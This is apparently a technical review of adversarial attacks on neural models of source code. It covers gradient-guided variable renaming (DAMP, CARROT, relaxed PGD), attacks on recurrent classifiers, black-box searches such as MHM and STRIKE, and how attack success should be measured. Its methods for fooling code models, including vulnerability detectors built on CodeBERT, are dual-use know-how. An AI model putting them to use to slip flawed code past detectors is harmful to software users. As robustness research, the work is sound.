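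The top of the list seems a sensible place to look. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, the full attack chose one of the 20 pieces with the highest gradient scores in 83% of cases. Some overlap was inevitable because the attack's choice was partly based on the gradient, but the other 17% of cases show that an additional source of information can lead the attack to choose names further down.

### Dividing by distance

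CARROT, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022 in *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, uses a different score:

$$S = \frac{e(t) - e(s)}{\lVert e(t) - e(s) \rVert} \cdot g$$

Dividing the predicted rise in loss by the distance between the two embeddings gives the predicted rise per unit of distance, so a name no longer scores high just because its embedding is far away.

In the example, `count` is $\sqrt{2}$ away from `i`, so its score falls from 1.5 to 1.06. `len` is about 1.03 away and scores 1.09, while `buf` scores 0.85. CARROT's score therefore ranks `len` first, and one gradient is enough without any extra width.

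The division also removes the advantage of moving far enough to change the prediction. Suppose the vocabulary also contains `idx`, with the embedding (0.1, 0.05). This lies exactly in the direction of the gradient, so its normalised score is 1.12, the highest. But the true loss at `idx` is only 0.12, and the label doesn't change. DAMP's score would rank `idx` last, at 0.125.

Recomputing the gradient at `idx` also fixes this mistake. CARROT's score is then 1.06 for `len` and 0.98 for `count`, so the second step picks `len` and succeeds. DAMP's score tends to select names that are too far away, while CARROT's can select names that are too close. Which error is worse depends on how far apart the useful names are in a particular model.

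### Choosing where to edit

So far, we have assumed that the attacker has chosen which variable to rename. A real program has many places to edit, and some edits also need new names.

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, separate choosing the edits from choosing the names. They first apply a sequence of edits without choosing names, which leaves a program with holes, called a sketch. For example, in `if (●1 > 0) ●2 = false`, the two holes stand for different variables. They then put a temporary token in each hole, take one gradient step on the one-hot vectors, and fill the holes using the argmax, ensuring that different variables get different names.

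This allows a gradient attack to include edits that have no gradient of their own, such as unrolling a `while` loop. The attacker can try the edit and use gradients only to choose names for any holes it leaves. The difficulty is the number of possible sequences. Five edits chosen from eight types already give $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences, before counting the places where each edit could go. Filling all the holes from one gradient is also approximate, because the attack scores each name while the other holes still contain temporary tokens.

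Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, use gradients to choose where to edit a program as well as what edit to make. They say that the earlier attack chose both at random, and they show why the choice matters with a short Python method called `__call__`. Renaming the loop variable `key` to `save` left the model's prediction unchanged, but renaming the parameter `a` to `datetime` changed it from `call` to `create`.

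They represent each token $i$ of the program as a one-hot vector $P_i$. A switch $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker edits that place and 0 otherwise, while another one-hot vector, $u_i$, specifies the replacement. The edited program is

$$P'_i = (1 - z_i) P_i + z_i u_i$$

and the attacker may choose at most $k$ places. A variable with several occurrences should count as one place, although the printed constraint, which simply adds up the switches, would count each occurrence. In one of their examples, the program contains only `b = 0` and `r = b + 5`. Renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` uses two places and changes the predicted function name from `foo` to `delete`.

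Adding a print statement changes what the program prints, though, so it breaks the earlier condition that the output must stay the same.

### Small steps between names

A switch that is either 0 or 1 doesn't allow small steps, so Srikant and colleagues relax the problem. Each $z_i$ can take any value from 0 to 1, and each $u_i$ becomes a set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A token can then be 60% `count` and 40% `len`, for example, with a blend of their embeddings. PGD works on these weights:

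$$z \leftarrow \Pi(z + \alpha \nabla_z J), \qquad u \leftarrow \Pi(u + \alpha \nabla_u J)$$

This version raises the loss for the correct label. Srikant and colleagues write it as lowering an "attack loss", which has to be the negative of $J$ for the attack to work.

The projection $\Pi$ restores the constraints after each step. For $u_i$, it subtracts the same amount from every weight and replaces negative results with zero, with the amount chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For $z$, it first clips each switch to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is above $k$, it instead subtracts the same amount from every unclipped switch and then clips, with the amount chosen so that the total is $k$. The paper's appendix appears to swap the formulas for $u$ and $z$.

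In the naming example, let $z = 1$ for `i`, start with all the weight on `i`, and use a step size of 0.2. The weights change as follows:

| Steps taken | `i` | `count` | `len` | `buf` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |

At first `count`, the name DAMP selects, gains the most weight. After two steps, the blended embedding has $b = 0.26$, where the slope for $b$ is negative. From then on `len` scores higher than `count`, and after six steps it has the largest weight. More steps would bring its weight close to 1. Unlike DAMP, this attack can change direction before it selects a name.

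The attack still has to turn the weights into a program. Srikant and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities and sample from them. After six steps, one sample would give `len` 41% of the time, `count` 38% of the time and `i` 21% of the time. Only `len` fools the model, so a sample would fail 59% of the time, even though the attack has been moving towards `len` for several steps. Taking the name with the largest weight would give `len` here, but in general a blend of names can fool the model when no single name in it does.

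The switch and the replacement also depend on each other. The gradient for $u_i$ contains a factor of $z_i$, so when the switch at a place is 0, the gradient gives no information about which name to use there. The gradient for $z_i$ is $(u_i - P_i) \cdot \nabla_{P'_i} J$, the predicted gain from the current replacement, which is zero if the replacement is the same as the original token. If an attack starts with every switch off and every replacement equal to the original token, both gradients are zero everywhere and gradient steps never change the program.

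Srikant and colleagues found that optimising both sets of variables together could also get stuck at a poor solution. They instead alternated between improving $z$ with $u$ fixed and improving $u$ with $z$ fixed. Each round takes about twice as much computation, but they needed three rounds instead of ten. They also smoothed the loss by averaging it over ten tiny random shifts, which reduces the effect of sudden changes in slope but takes about ten times as many gradient calculations. The alternating method with smoothing fooled the model most often in their experiments.

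### Does FGSM suit code poorly?

Zhang and colleagues argue in the CARROT paper that FGSM is poorly suited to source code. This is a fair criticism of the image version of FGSM, because an attacker who applies it to code has to round the result to the nearest name, and the outcome depends on an arbitrary step size.

The sign in FGSM is also hard to justify for names. FGSM uses it because the permitted changes to the input form a box, which a list of names does not. If the attacker replaces the gradient (1, 0.5) with its signs, (1, 1), the scores in the example become 2 for `count`, 1.7 for `buf` and 1.25 for `len`. Even an attack that tries the top two names would then miss `len`.

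The principle behind FGSM carries over to programs better than its formula does. FGSM finds the point in a box where a linear approximation of the loss is highest, and a single DAMP step finds the name in a list where it is highest. DAMP needs neither the sign of the gradient nor a nearest-neighbour search, so the objection doesn't apply to it in that form.

The distance between names remains a problem. On images, a small $\epsilon$ keeps the attack where the gradient is fairly reliable, but an attacker can't move two names closer together. CARROT's score reduces the preference for distant names but doesn't make the gradient more accurate for them. DAMP's search handles the error by running the model on each candidate and computing new gradients, and the method of Srikant and colleagues puts artificial points between the names. DAMP still changed 94% of code2vec's correct predictions by renaming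 one variable, so the problem is manageable for that model. But that figure comes from a search with a width and depth of two, and it does not show how often the first name from the first gradient would have been enough.

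## How is the damage of an attack measured?

The 94% for code2vec is a share of the programs that the model named correctly before the attack. Other studies count individual words in the output, or include programs that the model already got wrong, so two attacks that do similar damage can have very different percentages.

### One result, several headlines

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 programs right. An attack edits those 900 and makes the model's answer wrong for 450 of them.

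| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Share of correct answers left unchanged | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Accuracy under attack | 450 / 1,000 | 45% |
| Error rate over all programs | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| Fall in accuracy | 90% − 45% | 45 points |
| Relative loss of accuracy | 45 / 90 | 50% |

Someone promoting the attack could report that it raised the error rate from 10% to 55%, while the model's developer could report that half of the model's correct answers stayed correct. Both reports would be accurate, but the 55% includes the 10% of inputs that the model got wrong before the attack.

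The success rate also doesn't show how accurate the model was before the attack. Suppose a second model gets only 600 programs right, and the attack makes it get 150 of those wrong. Both models then get 450 programs right under attack, and the first is far better on unedited code, but the second looks much harder to fool because the attack's success rate against it is 25%.

A high success rate means less when the model performed poorly before the attack. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* introduced an attack called STRIKE, which flipped 98.88% of the correct answers of a vulnerability detector built on CodeBERT. That detector was only 63.76% accurate on a task with two possible answers. If it reliably classified about 28% of the functions and chose at random for the rest, more than half of its correct answers were due to chance, and a small edit could easily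 change those answers. A newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, was 61.86% accurate, and STRIKE flipped 99.96% of its correct answers.

For a defect detector, the direction of the error matters too. Suppose the 900 correct answers cover 450 flawed programs and 450 sound ones, and the attack flips 50 of the flawed and 400 of the sound. The success rate is still 50%, but the attack has hidden only 11% of the flaws the detector had caught. The STRIKE evaluation gives separate rates for the two directions, and for CodeBERT they were almost equal.

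### What the studies count

Yefet and colleagues report robustness, the share of correct predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, so a 94% success rate appears in their results as 6% robustness. For targeted attacks, they count the model as robust unless it predicts the target label, even if its prediction becomes wrong. Their headline success rate for targeted attacks, "up to 89%", is for renaming a variable with the easiest of ten target names. The average over all ten is about 39%.

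Srikant and colleagues count the words, or tokens, in a predicted function name:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{output tokens right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{output tokens right before the attack}}$$

If an attack changes a correct prediction of `get_user_name` to `get_file_name`, one of the three tokens is now wrong. The attack scores 33% on this prediction if damage is measured by token, but counts as a complete success if it is measured by whole name. Srikant and colleagues attacked only programs for which the model had predicted every token correctly, about 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java.

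Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead measure F1 on the whole test set. F1 combines precision $p$, the share of predicted words that belong in the true name, with recall $r$, the share of the true name's words that the model predicted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

F1 gives partial credit for partly correct names. For example, predicting `get_name` when the correct name is `get_user_name` gives precision $p = 1$, recall $r = 2/3$ and an F1 of 0.8. The average also includes programs that the model got wrong before the attack.

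The choice matters in practice because Srikant and colleagues tested the attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues on the same type of network, using Python programs from the same collection:

| Programs tested | F1 before | F1 after one edit | Fall | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 34.3 | 22.0 | 12.3 points | 36% |
| Only perfect predictions (Srikant and colleagues) | 100 | 78.2 | 21.8 points | 22% |

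The second experiment shows the larger fall in points but the smaller relative loss. Its token success rate is 19.87%. Some of the difference may be real, since a model is probably less sure of names that it gets only partly right. The two set-ups may also differ in details such as how the attack chose its edit.

In the CARROT paper, Zhang and colleagues measure damage as the relative loss of performance, which is the drop in score divided by the original score. This helps when comparing models that start from different scores, as long as the original score appears beside it.

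Success is harder to define for a model that writes summaries. The STRIKE evaluation counts an attack as successful when the summary's BLEU-4 score drops to zero, which happens when the summary shares no run of four words with a reference summary. This measure can count a change of wording as damage. For example, if the reference is "returns the largest value in the list", then "finds the maximum element of an array" scores zero even though it is a good summary.

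### Giving both attacks the same budget

An attack that is allowed to change more of the input will usually cause more damage, so a fair comparison of single-step and iterative attacks must give both the same budget. For continuous inputs, the budget includes the limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the perturbation. For programs, the closest equivalent is the number of sites the attack may edit. The success rate of Srikant and colleagues' strongest attack rose from about 50% with five sites to 60% with twenty, using the same algorithm. If an iterative attack edits five sites and a single-step attack edits one, comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of taking more steps.

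The number of candidate names is easier to overlook. Suppose a single-step attack tries only the top name from one gradient, while an iterative attack computes three gradients and tries ten names after each. Suppose also that the gradients are useless, and every name has an independent 10% chance of fooling the model. The single-step attack succeeds 10% of the time. The iterative attack tries 30 names and succeeds with probability

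$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

Recomputing the gradient contributed nothing here. The right comparison for the iterative attack is a single-step attack that tries the 30 names ranked highest by its one gradient. If the iterative attack still does better, the extra gradients are probably the reason.

The same applies to the search that Yefet and colleagues ran on code2vec. It could test six names, so the single-step attack compared with it should test the top six names from the first gradient. Even then, the search computes two more gradients than the single-step attack, making seven forward and three backward passes. With the same ten passes, a single-step attack could test eight names, because it needs only one backward pass.

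Two attacks that run for the same number of iterations may use very different amounts of computation, because a smoothed step takes about as much computation as ten ordinary ones. Srikant and colleagues plotted success against the number of iterations, which is more informative than a single cutoff but doesn't account for this difference.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, tested search methods that only see a model's outputs, and recorded how many times each one queried the model. These are averages over three models and four tasks:

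| Search method | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 26.19% | 824 |
| Greedy search | 45.14% | 24,916 |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.28% | 155,205 |

The genetic algorithm gained four points over greedy search but used six times as many queries. Greedy search used 30 times as many as random search, so these results don't show how much of its advantage over random search came from choosing names well. Random search might have done much better with 24,916 queries.

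Studies also average queries differently. Suppose an attack on 100 programs succeeds on 50 of them after 20 queries each and fails on the other 50 after 500 each. The average is 20 queries per successful program, but 260 per attacked program. Wen and colleagues describe their count as the queries used to generate successful examples, while the STRIKE evaluation divides total queries by the number of programs attacked. An attack that often fails appears to need far fewer queries when its failures are left out of the average.

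Running time can include work that a query count misses. STRIKE makes an average of 3.7 to 5.4 requests per program to a separate language model that proposes edits. These requests add to the running time but not to the number of queries to the model under attack. But running time also depends on the hardware and the quality of the implementation, so it can't replace counts such as the number of queries.

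Small differences between two attacks' success rates may also be due to chance. With 900 programs, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. Testing both attacks on the same programs makes the comparison more precise. The STRIKE evaluation does this, averages three runs, and uses a statistical test that compares the attacks program by program.

### Would a random name have worked?

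A model may change its answer after any renaming, even one chosen without a gradient. To measure what the gradient adds, an experiment needs a control that makes the same kind of edit with random names and the same number of tries.

Yefet and colleagues ran this control on code2vec, drawing random names from the training vocabulary. It changed 66% of the correct predictions, compared with 94% for the gradient attack. The gradient therefore added 28 points, and an attacker without access to it could still do most of the damage. The control also had several tries per program. If each try succeeded independently 16% of the time, at least one of six tries would succeed about 65% of the time.

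Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran a similar control for each type of edit. On a recurrent network with an F1 of 37.8 for Java, the falls in F1 were:

| Edit | Random name | Name chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Wrap the code in a try/catch block | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Unroll a `while` loop | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dead code does about half of its damage even when its name is random, but random renaming does almost no damage. Unrolling a loop doesn't involve choosing a name, so its two damage figures should match.

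In Srikant and colleagues' control, random edits at one site or at five had a success rate of exactly 0.00%, and they concluded that random edits have little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the 4.0-point fall above, from a similar network. Programs with perfect predictions may be more stable than average, but it is still strange that not a single token changed across thousands of programs. The result does not generalise to code2vec.

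### Does the edited program still work?

An edit that breaks the program shouldn't count as a success. If 50 of the 450 flipped programs in the first example no longer compile, the confirmed success rate is 400 out of 900, or 44%.

Renaming is fairly easy to check, but more varied edits need more checking, especially when a language model writes them. For STRIKE, automatic checks passed 99.58% of renamings but only 92.64% of rewritten control structures. The checks were inconclusive for most of the remaining rewrites.

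Running the code gives stronger evidence that an edit preserved the program's behavior. The vulnerability tests for STRIKE used Juliet, a collection of C programs with known flaws that comes with code for running them. The evaluation put each edited function back into its original file, then compiled and ran both versions. A flawed program had to fail in the same way as before, and a sound one had to finish normally with the same output. This check was possible for about 88% of the eligible programs. Among those, the success rate against CodeBERT fell from 98.82% to 97.57% after excluding edits that changed the result.

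Invalid edits therefore account for very little of STRIKE's success on Juliet. The other two tasks, clone detection and summarisation, used isolated pieces of code that could not be run in the evaluation.

### Would a reader notice the new name?

A valid edit can still look odd to a reviewer. Wen and colleagues asked three experienced developers to judge renamed programs. The developers found random strings such as `IXSfZ` unnatural in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 6% to 10% for names chosen to resemble the originals. The study used only three examples per search method, all from a single task, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

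With the genetic algorithm, random strings fooled the models 53.2% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the similar names. A ranking by success rate alone would therefore favour the random strings, which people are more likely to notice. This matters for gradient attacks because the gradient does not favour readable names over conspicuous strings such as `scsqbhj` and `IXSfZ`.

Automatic measures of naturalness are less convincing. The STRIKE evaluation compares the embeddings of the original and edited code, and every attack in its main comparison has an average similarity between 93% and 99%. The embeddings also come from a neural network, the kind of system that small edits are meant to fool. Twelve programmers therefore also rated 330 pairs of programs for similarity and naturalness.

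### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

When an attack fails on a program, another permitted edit may still succeed. If an attack leaves 450 of 900 correct answers unchanged, the model's true robustness to those edits is at most 50%. A better attack that changes another 100 would lower that limit to 39%.

Wen and colleagues found that different searches often fooled a model on different programs. The genetic algorithm succeeded 49.28% of the time and a greedy method called RNNS 45.76%, but at least one of the two succeeded 56.17% of the time. Running only the genetic algorithm would therefore have overestimated the models' robustness, putting it at 50.7% when it was at most 43.8%.

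The bound holds only if the successful edits are valid. If 50 of the 450 successful edits break the program, the true robustness could be as high as 56%, above the reported 50%. The bound also applies only to the permitted edits, so a model that resists renaming may still fail when an attacker adds dead code.

In simple cases, robustness can be checked exactly. An attacker who may rename one variable to any of 5,000 names can try them all, and if none works, the model is robust to that renaming. Replacing every variable name with the same placeholder also guarantees that renaming can't affect the model, but it removes useful information. In 2019, Yefet and colleagues knew of no general guarantees for discrete inputs such as code. The proofs they cited for continuous inputs covered networks with at most 88,000 learned parameters, while code2vec has about 350 million.

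A weak attack can make a model look robust. Yefet and colleagues measured 84% robustness for GNN-FiLM and 58% for GGNN, and suggested that GNN-FiLM relies more on program structure and less on names. But their attack may have been worse at finding names that change GNN-FiLM's predictions, even though it used a deeper search on that model.

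## What changes when the classifier is a recurrent network?

Code2vec works on paths through a syntax tree, and GGNN and GNN-FiLM on a graph. A recurrent network takes the tokens of a program in order, one at a time, and carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from each token to the next. If $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the state after that token is

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

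The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The learned weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ are the same at every position, so the network can process a program of any length. A classifier then predicts the label from the last state or an average of all the states.

The smallest recurrent network uses one number for each token and one for its state, for example $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$. If the state starts at 0 and the first three inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the states are 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18. The first token's effect on the state shrinks by at least half at every step.

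### How the gradient gets back to the first token

The attacker needs a gradient for every token, but a recurrent network contains a loop because each state depends on the one before it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) note in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* that earlier work on adversarial examples had not addressed this case. They unfolded the network, which means writing it out once per token. A 12-token program then becomes a 12-layer network with shared weights, and the ordinary chain rule applies.

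The usual name for this is backpropagation through time. The forward pass computes and stores all the states. The backward pass starts at the last state and works towards the first. Suppose the loss depends only on the last state, and write $d_t$ for the slope of the loss with respect to $h_t$. For the one-number network,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_t} = (1 - h_t^2)\,d_t, \qquad d_{t-1} = 0.5\,(1 - h_t^2)\,d_t$$

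The first formula gives the slope for token $t$, and the second passes the remainder back to the previous token. One backward pass therefore gives the slopes at all 12 positions, although the computer has to process them in order.

The factor $1 - h_t^2$ is never more than 1, so the slope at least halves with each step back. Take $d_{12} = 1$ and a variable that occurs at positions 2, 9 and 12:

| Position | Steps back from the end | Largest possible slope | Share of the sum |
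|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 89% |

The slopes only get this large if every state is zero. If every state were 0.8, they would be about 0.00000001, 0.002 and 0.36.

### Signs and name scores

What follows is reasoning from this small network, not an experimental finding.

FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so in embedding space it moves all three copies of the variable by the full $\epsilon$. The predicted rise in the loss is $1.126\epsilon$, and the copy at position 2 contributes almost none of it. Moving that copy does no harm when each number has its own limit, but it is wasteful if the attacker wants to change few tokens, because the signs don't show which of the three copies matters.

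A name score adds up the slopes of all the copies and keeps their sizes, so position 12 makes up nearly the whole sum. The attack in effect picks a name that works well at the variable's last occurrence. That is the right choice for this network, because the new name at position 2 can change the final state by at most about 0.002.

The order of summing the slopes and taking signs also matters, because in a larger network the slopes at different occurrences can have different signs. If the slopes were −0.001, −0.125 and 1, their sum would be 0.874, and the attacker should raise the number. An attack that took the sign of each slope first and then added the signs would get −1 and lower the number.

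But a token can matter even when its slope is small. Suppose the state before position 12 is 0 and $x_{12} = 3$. The last state is then 0.995, and the slope for $x_{12}$ is only 0.01 because tanh is nearly flat there. Using that slope, the attacker would expect a name that changes $x_{12}$ to −3 to lower the state by 0.06, but it actually lowers it by 1.99. The sign step has an advantage here because it moves the number by the full $\epsilon$ however small the slope is, while a name score may rank the best name low.

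This is also a reason to recompute the gradient. With two tokens, $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the slope for the first token is only 0.035 because tanh is nearly flat at the second. If the attacker renames the second token so that $x_2 = 0$, the slope for the first rises to 0.5, about 14 times as large. The attacker could not have known from the first gradient that the first token would become worth changing. Experiments would be needed to show how often this happens in a trained classifier.

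### Gates and averages

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the old state survives each token. An LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell $c_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the network multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The new content $\tilde{c}_t$ comes from the current token and the previous state, through a tanh as before. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Each has its own learned weights, for example

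$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A GRU has no separate cell. Its update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with new content, and its reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into that content:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U x_t + b)$$

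Some software swaps the roles of $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$.

An LSTM's gates change how quickly the gradient fades. Along the cell, the slope from position 12 back to position 2 is the product of ten forget gates. If each gate is 0.5, the product is 0.001 again, but if each is 0.95, it is 0.60. (The gradient also has other routes, through the gates themselves.) An LSTM can therefore keep an early name relevant to the end of the program, where an attacker can make use of it. The gates also depend on the tokens, so a new name may close a forget gate and erase what came before it. Slopes computed before the renaming are then a poor guide at other positions.

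The way the classifier uses the states matters at least as much. Papernot and his co-authors averaged the states of their LSTM, and the LSTMs in the two code studies below also take an average and run in both directions, with one part going from the first token to the last and another going back. Applied to the one-number network, these choices give the following largest possible slopes:

| Position | Last state only | Average of the states | Averages in both directions, added |
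|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| 9 | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.323 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

With a plain average of the states, the early occurrence matters most because it affects eleven of the twelve. When the network reads in both directions, the three occurrences matter almost equally. So the steep fading in the first column poorly describes the recurrent classifiers that researchers have attacked.

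### The first attacks on recurrent networks

Papernot and his co-authors pointed out that FGSM needs no adaptation for a recurrent network, as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Words aren't continuous, so they used a different method for their main experiment, which targeted an LSTM that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The LSTM had a 10,000-word vocabulary and 128-dimensional embeddings.

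For a chosen word in the review, the attack computes how the score of the current label changes with each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding. It then searches the dictionary for the word whose embedding differs from the original in the directions that lower the score, comparing only signs, and substitutes it. If the label hasn't changed, the attack moves on to another word. In the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to change the label.

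The attack changed an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06 and fooled the network on all 2,000 training reviews. The word count is more informative than the success rate, because the attack can change any number of words and is designed to continue until the label changes. The results cover only the training reviews, all of which the network had labelled correctly, compared with 78.21% of the test reviews. The experiment had no control with random words.

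The published algorithm makes many edits but always uses the gradient computed on the original review. If the program followed it exactly, one gradient guided about nine replacements, and the later replacements did not account for the earlier ones. The attack's success is therefore weak evidence on whether recomputing the gradient between edits is worthwhile.

In a second experiment, Papernot and colleagues used a plain recurrent network that turned one sequence of numbers into another. They built the data so that each output depended on an input one or two steps earlier. They used the gradients to choose which inputs to change, and changed those at steps 4 and 6 to alter the outputs at steps 5 and 8. They show one example and report no success rate, but the example illustrates that gradients can locate which earlier input an output depends on.

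### Random renaming against an LSTM

The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), a black-box renaming attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, was an early test on recurrent models of code. The target models classified C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming problems each program solved. One target was a two-layer LSTM with 92.9% accuracy. The other, ASTNN, had 98.2% accuracy and is partly recurrent. It cuts the syntax tree into statements, encodes each one, and passes the results in order through a GRU.

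They attacked 1,000 correctly classified programs for each model and compared MHM with a genetic algorithm designed for ordinary text:

| Attack | Model | Changed the label | Still valid code, among those | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | LSTM | 92.5% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| MHM | LSTM | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
| MHM | ASTNN | 92.1% | 100% | 92.1% |

The genetic algorithm replaces single words without regard to the rules of the programming language, so most of its programs that fool the classifier don't compile. It couldn't attack ASTNN, because that model has to parse a program before classifying it.

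In one program, renaming the variable `sushu` (romanized Chinese for "prime number") to `maxindex` made the model misclassify the program. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers rely on names that happen to occur with a particular problem. The more accurate model was also easier to fool here, so high accuracy on ordinary programs did not protect it from the attack.

MHM uses no gradients, so these results are a baseline for the gradient attacks. An attack with access to an LSTM's weights should exceed 71.3%, or match it with less computation.

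### What the gradient adds

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) tested CARROT, the gradient attack with the distance-adjusted name score, alongside MHM on a GRU, an LSTM, ASTNN and four other models. The GRU and LSTM were bidirectional and took a weighted average of their states. The three tasks were classifying programs by the problem they solve, detecting clones, and predicting whether a program was correct, gave a wrong answer, ran too long or crashed (defect prediction).

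| Task | GRU | LSTM | ASTNN | Upper limit on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by problem (accuracy) | 93.8% | 95.6% | 98.0% | Below 2% |
| Clone detection (F1) | 81.0% | 90.7% | 94.6% | Above 40% |
| Defect prediction (F1) | 72.6% | 73.9% | 75.0% | Below 2% |

The first three numeric columns show performance on unedited programs. The last shows estimated robustness after CARROT tried both renaming and edits to whole statements. On defect prediction, the attack cut the F1 of all three models by more than 95%.

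Clone detection was much more robust to the attacks. Part of the reason may be the data, which contain about 14 pairs of unrelated programs for every pair of clones. For most pairs, the attacker has to make two unrelated programs look alike, which is probably harder than making two similar programs look different. The paper says only that robustness seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

Averaged over recurrent and non-recurrent models, renaming with CARROT reduced performance by 87.2% in relative terms, compared with 75.5% for MHM. For the GRU, LSTM and ASTNN alone, CARROT reduced it by 93.2%.

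CARROT also needed fewer calls to the model, averaging 192 per successful attack against 457 for MHM. The 192 is the average of CARROT's renaming attack, at 174 calls, and its statement attack, at 210. MHM only renames, so the fairer comparison is 174 against 457. CARROT also needs backward passes to compute gradients, which a count of calls may not include, but its renaming attack still took less time, at 2.6 seconds per success against 5.8 for MHM. That is about 15 milliseconds per call for CARROT and 13 for MHM, so the backward passes don't cancel the time saved by making fewer calls.

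These results don't show that repetition helps, because both attacks rename repeatedly. For these three models, both also had the same 40 candidate names and the same maximum of 50 rounds, so the gap between them is mainly evidence that using the gradient helps. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, because to try to escape dead ends, MHM sometimes accepts a name that makes the attack worse.

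Measuring the value of repetition would require comparing CARROT with a version that computes only one gradient but makes the same number of calls to the model. The closest evidence in *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* is a plot of attack success against the number of calls, for the GRU and LSTM on the first task. CARROT found most of its adversarial programs early, and then its success rate levelled off. The later rounds therefore added little, but CARROT may already have computed several gradients in the early ones.

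### Where random search did better

CARROT did much worse than MHM in two cases, both in clone detection, when attacking ASTNN and TBCNN, a tree-based model that isn't recurrent. In the logs, CARROT's renaming often got stuck at a local optimum, where no name it tried improved on the current one, as in the two-peak example. MHM sometimes accepts a worse name, which looks wasteful elsewhere but probably helped it here.

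Plain random renaming also did a lot of damage. Over up to 100 rounds, with one new name in each, it reduced the performance of the GRU by 66.1%, the LSTM by 60.0% and ASTNN by 45.7% on average across the three tasks. Random edits had a near-zero effect on the networks that name functions, but those controls made only one random edit, or five at most, and the task was different.

CARROT still did far more damage than random renaming, but it could try many more names, so the gradient may not explain the whole difference. The comparison with MHM is less affected by this problem.

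ASTNN was the easier target for MHM in 2020, but in the random results here it lost less than the GRU or the LSTM. The two studies measure damage differently, and the second averages over three tasks while the first used one, so neither settles which design is more robust.

There is little evidence that recurrence itself is the weakness. CodeBERT is a transformer, so it passes no state from token to token, yet random renaming reduced its performance by 61.6% on the two tasks where the researchers attacked it. That is about the same as the LSTM's average over three tasks. CARROT's renaming cut CodeBERT's F1 by more than 90%.

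The study also asked nine volunteers, all computer science students, to look for odd parts in programs that had fooled the LSTM. There were 25 programs for each attack:

| Renaming attack | Unusual parts found per program |
|---|---|
| Random renaming | 1.019 |
| MHM | 0.965 |
| CARROT | 0.839 |

The original programs had about half as many as CARROT's. The paper suggests, as one possible explanation, that the gradient may let the attack succeed with fewer changes. With 25 programs per attack, the differences between the attacks could easily be due to chance, but people could clearly still notice the new names.

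### Has anyone compared FGSM and I-FGSM directly?

A limited search, which included work on vulnerability detection and authorship attribution, found no study that compared FGSM with I-FGSM or PGD on an LSTM or GRU code classifier. In the closest study, Srikant and colleagues varied the number of gradient iterations in attacks on a network that takes token sequences as input, but that network predicts function names, and they did not test FGSM. More iterations did not improve the earlier attack they used as a baseline.

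Direct comparisons do exist for other kinds of data. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023) tested plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, among others, and reports that FGSM was stronger than both BIM and PGD. It suggests that BIM did worst because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too, so that can't explain the gap between them. A more likely cause would be that the steps were too small to reach the edge of the box, as with the intrusion detector earlier. The paper looks like a student project, and it's weak evidence that single-step attacks are stronger than iterative ones on a recurrent network.

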